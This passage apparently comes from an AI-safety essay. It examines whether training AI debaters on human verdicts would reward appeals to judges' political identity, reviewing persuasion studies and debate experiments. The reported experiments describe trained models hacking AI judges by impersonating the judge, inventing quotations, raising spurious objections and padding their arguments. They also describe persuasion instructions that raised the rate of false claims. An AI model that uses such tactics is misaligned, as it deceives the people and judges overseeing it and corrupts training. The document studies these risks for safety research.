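Later studies seemed to support the idea. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) found that affirmation made Democrats and Republicans more favourable to the other party's candidate around the 2008 presidential election, a statistically significant effect in a sample of 110 partisans. But the published record looks fragile. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, list thirteen earlier studies of self-affirmation in politics, all of which reported at least one significant result. In five of them, the key p-value was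 between 0.03 and 0.05. Well-powered studies of a real effect would mostly produce much smaller p-values, so this pattern suggests that researchers left their failures unpublished.

Lyons and colleagues asked for those missing studies and combined eleven experiments by eight research teams, with about 8,300 participants, on subjects such as conspiracy theories, climate change, immigration and dislike of the other party. Affirmation had little effect on the people it should have helped most. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was −0.019, with a confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. That interval is surprisingly wide, and some individual studies are more informative. In the largest, with nearly 3,800 people, the estimates for two kinds of conspiracy belief were 0.02 and 0.01, with standard errors of 0.01.

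These experiments adapted the self-affirmation method instead of repeating the original experiments. More than half of the participants also received no new information to evaluate, whereas a debate judge always does. But Lyons and colleagues got similar results when they reanalysed the experiments that did provide information. In one of these, affirmation changed how people rated climate news by only 0.01 on the same scale. Self-affirmation may still work in some narrow circumstances, but a developer shouldn't expect a short essay to make judges much fairer.

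### A climate study and a welcome solution

Hierarchical individualists, who value industry and dislike regulation, may resist evidence about the climate because they expect it to lead to limits on industry. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested whether proposing a different solution would change how people judged the evidence.

In one study, about 3,000 people in the United States and England evaluated the same scientific information on climate change. Beforehand, some read about geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Others read about stricter limits on emissions or, in the control group, about something unrelated. Cultural groups disagreed less about whether the climate science was valid after reading about geoengineering. The researchers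 also tested whether the prospect of a technical fix made people complacent, but people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

Unlike in the gun-ban experiment, the evidence here pointed the same way for everyone. Random assignment also made prior beliefs about the climate similar on average across conditions, so those beliefs can't explain why the ratings differed. Whether geoengineering is possible doesn't affect whether a climate study is sound, so people must have been responding to something other than the strength of the evidence.

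Something other than group standing might explain this. A person who dislikes regulation could welcome geoengineering without caring what anybody else thinks. Less disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. If the study is sound, the gap should close because sceptics trust it more, but the gap would also close if people who already trusted the study came to trust it less.

### Arguing from the other side's values

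Moral reframing is based on moral foundations theory, which describes moral judgement in terms of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives often put more weight on the other three.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that environmental messages mostly appealed to care and the avoidance of harm. When they rewrote the case for protecting the environment in terms of purity, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In a 2015 paper with six studies, they found that people tended to argue from their own values even when addressing opponents, and that arguments based on the opponents' values were typically more effective. The studies covered issues including same-sex marriage, universal health care, military spending and making English the official language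 of the United States. Most later experiments also had favourable results, but some did not.

These experiments mainly measured opinions about what a government should do, whereas identity-protective cognition concerns beliefs about facts. Someone who supports military spending after hearing that the armed forces give poor recruits a fair chance has found a new reason for the policy, but may not have changed their mind about any fact. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about policy debates than about factual ones, such as whether a gun ban reduced crime.

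An early attempt to automate moral reframing had weak results. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes a system that generated arguments with a chosen moral emphasis. Participants ranked three arguments, two of them morally framed and one without a controlled emphasis. Conservatives ranked a morally framed argument first 75% of the time and liberals 63%. Random ranking would give 67%, so conservatives had a slight preference for morally framed arguments and liberals had none.

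### What makes a conversational AI persuasive

Newer models write far better arguments, and researchers have tested them on far more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including moral reframing and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

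The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The next table compares the other strategies with the basic one. The effects are averages across the experiments, but the number of checkable factual claims per conversation comes from the last experiment, which used the most advanced models.

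| Strategy | Effect compared with basic instruction | Factual claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Rhetoric from parliamentary debates | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Saying that similar or important people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | 2.1 |
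| Listening first, then arguing (deep canvassing) | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The model was less persuasive with moral reframing than with no strategy, by 1.8 points in the last experiment. Appeals to what similar people think, which also address group membership, were no more persuasive than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between strategies to how much information the models gave. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. This suggests that moral reframing did badly partly because the models used moral language in place of facts. But the lack of facts seems to explain only part of the result. In the last experiment, moral reframing produced about two fewer claims than the basic instruction, which would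 predict a loss of about 0.7 points, less than half the loss the researchers found.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, either. In that experiment, appeals to what others think contained almost as many claims as the parliamentary rhetoric but were about two points less persuasive. A statement that most nurses support a policy counts as a factual claim, but it gives the listener little information about whether the policy works.

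The result doesn't show that moral framing is useless. The experiment didn't compare a full set of facts with and without a moral frame, which is what a debater would care about. Most importantly, moral reframing is meant for people who start out opposed, while these averages include people who already agreed.

### Tailored and untailored messages

An AI could also tailor its arguments to what it knows about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in several ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In others, they trained models on conversations that also included details such as age, ideology and party. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Asking the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as tailoring did on average.

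A smaller experiment had a similar result. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), AI-written arguments moved people 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view, and personalised messages did no better than a single generic one.

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for moral tailoring. The researchers measured the moral values of 2,877 Americans and randomly assigned about half to a short conversation with GPT-4o, which used each person's strongest values to argue for transgender rights. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure.

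A week later, the effect on willingness to take action had mostly disappeared, and the effect on warmth towards transgender people had fallen by more than half. The adjusted estimate for policy attitudes was still about 0.09, but it was no longer statistically significant because more than half the participants had dropped out.

The control group had no conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral tailoring from the effect of talking to a persuasive AI. The researchers found larger immediate effects in conversations where the AI's arguments matched the person's values more closely. But the AI was responding to what people wrote, and a receptive person may have made it easier for the AI to keep its arguments focused on those values.

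Arguments from values can also backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined how liberals explained their views on defence spending before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for an increase. Of 176 liberals, 40% changed their reasoning, 39% kept or strengthened it, and 21% became more attached to values that opposed the chatbot's. Most still opposed high defence spending, so the reasons people give seem to be easier to change than their conclusions.

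Information matters less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had newer models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, and combining all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7. Another strategy, identity labelling, which connects an action with the kind of person someone is, didn't stand out.

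A debate verdict on a factual question is probably more like an opinion than an action, since the judge is deciding what to believe, but this isn't obvious. The effects on signing also appeared mostly among people who already supported the cause, whereas a debater most needs to persuade a judge who leans the other way.

### Turning identity against the speaker

A judge's identity can also make her less open to an argument if she believes the speaker is on the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In a short conversation with each person, ChatGPT tried to change their mind without making anything up.

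Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with details of OpenAI head Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. All the details were true, but the researchers selected them based on which party the reader opposed.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
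|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (between 16% and 40%) |

A general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference. With no message, 34% of people gave up the mistaken view completely, compared with 22% after the strongest message.

People who got the warning wrote more and argued back more, as Taber and Lodge's students did when they read arguments they disliked, so the warning hadn't made them lose interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But if identity protection were the cause, the warning should have had its greatest effect on strong partisans and on people who most dislike the other party, and the researchers found no significant sign of either. Reasonable caution about a slanted source may also explain some of the 28%, and the experiment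 can't show how much.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, similarly found that people changed their minds less when a model argued against their own party. Models told to argue for one side moved attitudes over 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions.

In AI debate, both debaters are often copies of the same model, so a judge who distrusts the model should distrust them equally. But one debater could still associate the other's sources or conclusion with people the judge dislikes. It can do this without any new evidence about the question, and an honest opponent may then have to use part of a short debate to defend a source instead of explaining what the source found.

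### Using a frame for true and false claims

Supporters of identity-affirming framing can argue that no presentation of evidence is neutral. People usually hear about climate science together with calls to limit emissions, and that framing makes the science harder for some of them to accept. If a judge rejects a sound study because she associates it with a policy it doesn't mention, removing that association helps her evaluate the study on its merits. She might well approve if she knew what the debater was doing.

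The objection is that the frame influences the judge for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. A debater can usually find an appealing frame for a false claim too, so the frame itself has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Appealing to values the speaker doesn't hold is also somewhat deceptive, even when the conclusion is true.

Whether a frame improves judgement depends on how it affects the judge's response to bad evidence as well as good. Suppose a judge is considering evidence against her group's position. These invented figures show two ways a frame could make her more open to it:

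| | Accepts sound evidence | Accepts unsound evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No frame | 40% | 10% |
| A frame that makes her less defensive | 70% | 10% |
| A frame that makes the conclusion attractive | 70% | 40% |

Both frames lead her to accept more sound evidence. But with the second, she is no better at telling sound evidence from unsound than she was at the start, because the difference is still 30 points. In an experiment that used only sound evidence, both frames would appear equally successful.

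The experiments on self-affirmation and geoengineering did not test unsound evidence. Cohen and colleagues used a report they considered cogent, and Kahan and colleagues used real climate science. To find out whether a frame helps people judge evidence or only makes them more receptive to it, researchers would need to show people sound and unsound evidence, with and without the frame, and measure how well they tell the two apart.

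The AI experiments give some reason to worry about unsound evidence even without an identity frame. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Across the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. One model told to make up information was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, so the false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded.

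An opponent could expose some of those falsehoods, but probably not all of them if there are more than twenty. A frame needs a different kind of reply, because the debater may not have said anything false. The opponent can point out that geoengineering has nothing to do with whether a climate study is sound, but these experiments don't show whether that would restore a judge's scepticism.

One advantage of affirming the person is that a developer can do it for every judge before the debate starts, so it doesn't favour either debater. A welcome solution or a moral argument supports only one side, and helps most when the judge would otherwise resist that side. This helps the honest debater if the judge is inclined to resist the truth, but if she is inclined to accept it, it helps the dishonest debater and may persuade her of something false that loyalty to her group would have led her to reject.

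## How debate training could reward appeals to identity

Training makes winning arguments more common, regardless of why they win. Some arguments may win because they make one answer look like the one the judge's own group would give. If these appeals to identity work, debaters could learn to make them without anyone intending it.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a town's needle exchange reduced new HIV infections, and in fact it did. The debater arguing that it didn't can dispute the infection counts. It can also mention that the researchers who collected them campaign for drug legalisation, and that the town's police and church leaders think the programme failed. Both statements may be true, and a fair judge would give the researchers' politics some weight, but a judge whose friends side with the police may give them far too much.

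The argument that training would encourage such appeals has four premises:

| Premise | Evidence | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts shift towards the answer that fits the judge's identity | Good, though mostly from people who judged evidence without a debate | The shift may be small |
| Debaters can find arguments that trigger the shift | Indirect | Plain facts may persuade better |
| Training rewards whatever wins | Strong | Developers can restrict what debaters do |
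| The opponent does not fully undo the shift | Thin, and none of it about identity | The opponent can name the appeal and restate the evidence |

If all four are true, debaters will make more identity appeals as training continues. But false answers won't necessarily win more often, because the truthful side can make identity appeals too.

### Finding an appeal that works

The congeniality gap is good evidence that verdicts shift, even though researchers disagree about its cause. A debater can exploit either a judge's prior beliefs or her group loyalty. However, the gap was only about 9 points in the most careful experiment, and participants read a table without seeing anyone argue about it.

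There is also evidence that models in training find a judge's weaknesses without being told to look for them. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained without a critic began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them when training was 30% complete. Over the same training, the AI judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues remark in a summary of the work that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task.

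Training can reinforce an argument only if the model sometimes produces it. Language models learn from a lot of political writing, so they probably produce some identity appeals by chance. They also respond to information about their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models that could choose a side tended to prefer the side that suited the judge's persona over the side that matched their own prior beliefs, although they were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed.

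The best reason to doubt that debaters would settle on identity appeals comes from the framing experiments, in which facts increased persuasion more than moral reframing or tailoring did. If facts win more debates, training will favour facts. However, a debater defending a false answer may have few good facts, and the framing experiments didn't test whether an identity appeal works better than weak evidence.

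### Instructions, rewards and rules

Training rewards whatever wins, because the reward is the judge's verdict. Instructions may not restrain the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tried two versions of the critic's instructions. One told it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only serious flaws, and the other told it to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, both critics behaved the same way, raising quibbles and rarely conceding.

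The reward can also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but later in training it solved the problems correctly anyway, because correct solutions won. Whether this pressure helps or harms therefore depends on what the judge rewards.

Developers can also change the rules of the debate. In early trials without a limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict them with rules like this.

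A rule against identity appeals is much harder to write than a word limit, which a program can enforce by counting words. A ban on naming political parties would catch only the crudest appeals, and a ban on discussing who funded a study would also exclude some legitimate criticism. The developer could train a second model to detect and penalise identity appeals, but training would then reward the debaters for finding persuasive appeals that this model misses.

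### A toy model

A simple model shows who gains from an identity appeal and how much this depends on the judges. It expresses the truthful side's chance of winning in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds of zero is an even chance, and a log-odds of x is a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the truthful side starts at 0.8, and the false side then makes an identity appeal. The appeal moves matching judges, whose group favours the false answer, by −1.2 and opposed judges, whose group rejects it, by +1.2.

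| Situation | Log-odds for the truth | Truth wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 0.8 | 69% | 31% |
| Appeal, matching judge | −0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| Appeal, opposed judge | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |

If every judge in the pool is a matching judge, the appeal raises the false side's win rate from 31% to 60%. If the pool is evenly split, the rate rises only to 36%, the average of 60% and 12%.

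The split pool removes most, but not all, of the false side's gain. The truthful side was already ahead, so it gains only 19 points among opposed judges and loses 29 among matching ones. With these numbers, the appeal helps the false side whenever more than about 40% of the judges match.

When judges are evenly split between two groups, dividing them by identity always helps the side that was losing on the merits, because the verdicts then depend less on the merits. If the truthful side answered with an equally strong appeal to the other group, its win rate would fall from 64% to 56%. An honest debater that is ahead in such a pool therefore wins more often by keeping to the evidence.

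The composition of the pool also affects how quickly training would reinforce the appeal. To distinguish a gain of 5 points from chance, a developer or training algorithm would need roughly 35 times as many debates as it would for a gain of 29 points.

A one-sided pool of judges can also look better on average than it is. Suppose the true answer suits the judges' group on half the questions, and whichever side suits the group makes the appeal. The true answer then wins 88% of debates when it suits the group and 40% when it doesn't. The average is 64%, only 5 points below the rate without appeals, but on half the questions training now rewards debaters for defending the false answer.

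These shifts are deliberately large. They make the odds of a correct verdict differ by a factor of 11 between the two kinds of judge. The factor was about 7 for the most numerate participants in the original gun-ban experiment, and most later estimates are smaller. With a shift of 0.35, the false side would win 39% of debates before a one-sided pool of judges and still only about 31% before a split one.

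An appeal to identity makes a false answer the likely winner only if it shifts judges by more than the truthful side's lead. Truths that are hard to explain are therefore the most vulnerable. If judges find the truth only slightly more convincing, with log-odds of 0.2 in its favor, a shift of 0.35 toward the false answer cuts the truth's win rate from 55% to 46%.

The model leaves out several factors that could make appeals to identity more rewarding. Debaters may know something about the judge. In an evenly split pool, a false debater that could recognise matching judges and appeal only to them would win 45% of its debates instead of 36%. Appeals may also attract matching judges more strongly than they repel opposed ones, and a split pool would then cancel less of the effect. Real judges belong to many groups, so a pool that is balanced by party may be one-sided on religion or class.

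The most important omission is the opponent's reply.

### Naming the appeal

In the needle-exchange debate, the honest debater could point out that its opponent has said who dislikes the programme but not what happened to infections, then cite hospital records showing 40 new cases the year before the exchange opened and 18 the year after. This would show the judge that the appeal has little to do with the question and give her a fact she can check without trusting the researchers. Similar help nearly eliminated the congeniality gap among Ballarini and Sloman's numerate students.

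The reply can help judges and still fail to discourage the appeal. If every judge in the toy model is a matching judge and the reply undoes half the shift, the truth wins 55% of debates. But the false side wins the other 45%, more than the 31% it would win without the appeal, so training continues to reward the appeal. To remove that reward, the reply must undo the whole shift or make judges hold the attempt against the debater who made it.

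The reply also leaves the truthful side fewer words for evidence. If that reduces its lead from 0.8 to 0.5 and the reply undoes half the shift, the false side wins 52% of debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for a critic to help an AI judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check rather than testimony to summarise. A capable debater will often meet the first condition on a political question. But a human judge may fail the second if she checks only the claims she dislikes, as Kahan and colleagues think numerate people do.

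### Rhetoric in a detective story

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can still sway people when they hear both sides. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. For most of the debates, they then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- anchoring, or giving too much weight to what comes first
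- a preference for longer arguments
- a failure to notice logical fallacies
- deference to jargon

Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, and those who chose the culprit earned a 50-cent bonus. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is about 0.35 in log-odds if the sides start out even. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to show whether some techniques work better than others.

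The result supports the general claim that a debate doesn't cancel every irrelevant influence. It is weaker evidence on whether an opponent can counter one, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns as they were in the original debate. The opponent therefore never mentioned the jargon or pointed out the fallacy, though a trained debater might have.

The experiment also didn't test identity. Liu and colleagues excluded confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone, and the suspects in a detective story aren't a partisan issue. An identity appeal could be stronger than jargon because it involves something the judge cares about. It could also be weaker when the judges belong to different parties, since it may put some of them off, while long arguments may impress judges of every party.

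Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none of them away. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric already selected for swaying AI judges. Training would select far more strongly, over many thousands of debates, and debaters could learn to tailor their arguments to the judges. But the researchers told the models which techniques to use, so the experiment can't show whether debaters would discover them on their own.

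Two other findings give some support to naming the appeal and restating the evidence. About 30% of the people who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other readers chose it 63% of the time. Among people who gave explanations, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time.

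Neither finding shows that a warning or a reminder would work. People answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who focus on physical evidence may also be better at solving mysteries. A direct test would show judges the same identity appeal against three opponents: one that ignores it, one that restates the evidence, and one that restates the evidence and points out the appeal.

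Pointing out an appeal to identity may be more delicate than pointing out a fallacy. A judge can admit that jargon impressed her without risking her standing in her group. If a debater tells her that her politics are affecting her verdict, she may take it as an attack on her group and trust that debater less. The jurors who watched the protest video might well have rejected the suggestion that their values had influenced them. An honest debater might therefore do better to restate the evidence and say nothing about the judge.

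### What training has done to AI judges

The available training experiments used AI judges, and their results differ on how much an opponent protects the judge. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made verdicts more accurate. The rationale was that debates between more skilled models should produce better judgements as long as the models' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them. Identity appeals could prevent this improvement, because even a perfect refutation won't change the verdict if the judge won't accept it.

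Kenton and colleagues found that a critic reduced reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when trained with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the answer key produced 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. The critic also kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. This is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

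The critics pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but they also quibbled about ambiguous wording. They sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes by quibbling, but rarely a majority.

The tactics were worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solver's work and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The extra round, in which the solver replied, made up for the weaker judge, even though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. This is the closest evidence here on whether a reply can counter a manipulative argument. But an invented quotation is easy to expose because the judge can check it against the original, whereas an identity appeal may contain nothing false.

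Another of their experiments suggests that knowing the truth isn't enough to convince a judge of it. They trained the critic with the answer key in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They think this may be because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A human judge with a group to defend could be even harder to correct than this AI judge, which had no stake in the answer.

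Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that went less well. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the AI judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training. Among other differences between the experiments, the model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier set. Perhaps a critic is more likely to invent mistakes when there are few real ones to find.

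Hacking also occurs when a model judges itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a model does not reliably judge whether an answer it has been shown is correct. A model trained with its own verdicts as the reward, and no answer key, can therefore become more convincing without being right more often.

Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on tasks involving value judgements than on mathematics, because a judge without an objective standard will find it harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering one. The questions on which identity appeals would most help a debater often involve value judgements.

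### A limit on how often judges are wrong

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a protocol must withstand the worst claims a debater can steer towards, so good judging in an average debate isn't enough. This matters especially in recursive debates, such as the one about primes, where a single mistaken belief could decide the outcome.

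AISI researchers have proposed one way to limit the damage from such errors. They assume that the judge H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. For a question x drawn from some distribution μ, this means

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε.

Their protocol lets one debater challenge the judge's answers:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
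2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones the judge may get wrong. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

Bob can use this power to mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers, so Alice can't win by exploiting those errors. He can also use it dishonestly, so if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

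A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down. The AISI researchers suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The developer can test Cliff on a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out most of Bob's strategy in advance, which the researchers admit could be very hard.

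The protocol can also prevent Alice from proving true claims, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out with a different example. Suppose ε is 1%, and questions about needle exchanges make up less than 1% of all questions. Bob can mark every one of them and reverse the judge's answers. Alice can then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any judgement about needle exchanges.

Identity-protective cognition makes it especially difficult to choose μ, because the errors it causes cluster on particular subjects and trained debaters can steer towards those subjects. A debate about whether a flood barrier will last fifty years could depend on the strength of the concrete, which judges of every political party would assess in much the same way. But a debater could steer it towards whether climate scientists can be trusted about sea levels. If judges are wrong about only 1% of ordinary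 questions, but debaters make 30% of debates depend on a question that judges get wrong, judges will be wrong about the deciding question in 30% of debates.

If μ is the distribution of questions that people ordinarily face, a small ε may be realistic. But the 1% of questions on which Bob may change the answer could then include most of those that trained debaters raise, and he could overturn sound answers as easily as mistaken ones. If μ is instead the distribution of questions that debaters put to judges, the limit constrains Bob more, but the judges are much less likely to satisfy it, because debaters gain by finding questions that judges get wrong. The AISI researchers recognise this problem in general terms. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI-generated research, where training for human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

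People can often guess where identity errors will occur, which makes them easier to address than unknown errors. The AISI researchers hope to deal separately with errors whose location is known, and a developer could exclude debates about guns or immigration. But the nanotechnology experiment suggests that no list of excluded subjects would ever be complete. Debaters could also raise an excluded subject in a debate about something else, such as a flood barrier.

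It is also unclear how anyone would measure ε on questions with no answer key. The AISI researchers suggest having larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions, then comparing their answers with the judge's. This should reveal careless mistakes. But a larger team from the same party may repeat an identity error, and extra time to think made some people more sympathetic to bad arguments about the climate. Another suggestion is to raise ε until debates stop making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how often the judges are wrong.

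## Debate experiments with judges who hold strong prior beliefs

A judge's bias does lasting damage in training only if it persists after the debate. Two experiments come closest to testing whether it does, because the researchers recorded each human judge's beliefs before the AI systems argued. One was about COVID-19, which bitterly divided Americans, and the other about technologies most people have never thought about.

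### Believers and sceptics judge COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about the COVID-19 pandemic. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The questions came from a pool of 121 claims that scientific papers could settle, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. The debaters could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources, and the judge could not see the sources themselves. In the consultancies, the assigned answer was wrong about half the time. The judges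 completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

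Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They summarise its benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. About half of the 15.2 points comes from consultancy making mainstream judges less accurate, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that debate mainly helps people who already accept the science. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

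Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 60% of the time when a lone consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust an AI that cites them, while sceptics distrust both. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but their figures suggest otherwise. When a consultant contradicted them, judges of both kinds ended up agreeing with it in about 60% of sessions. These judges were often too easy to persuade, whereas identity-protective cognition should make people too hard to persuade.

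When a second AI argued the other side, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one much less often (in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies). Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies, so judges scored worse after a consultancy than they would have by always answering 50%.

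Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had given with a confidence of 70 or more. Unbiased judges would show the same pattern, but judges are likely to be confident in an error that their whole social circle shares.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from having better and more practised judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain within the debates doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy, but less careful judges might have gained less.

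It is also doubtful how much the judges' views about the pandemic affected their answers. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, at 62.0% against 64.2%. Either most of the claims were too technical for loyalties to matter, or the errors cancelled out. For example, a sceptic might readily accept the true claim that cloth masks are inferior and reject another true claim that favours masks. Rahman and colleagues report each group's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy on claims whose truth suited the group and on those whose truth didn't, so the averages could hide a congeniality gap.

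### Debaters who relied on evidence

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was presenting evidence that contradicted the other side, which the models detected in about 67% of debaters' arguments and 43% to 56% of consultants'. Building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories were rare, even though the consultants' instructions allowed emotional appeals and put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

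This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers took their list of strategies from work on talking people out of conspiracy theories, and the list has no category for telling a judge which answer her own side prefers. An attack on the politics of a study's authors would probably have counted as "critical thinking", which includes questioning sources. The debaters also didn't know whether they were addressing a believer or a sceptic. Most importantly, nobody had trained them on the verdicts, so they couldn't learn which arguments worked on these judges.

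### Subjects on which few people have taken sides

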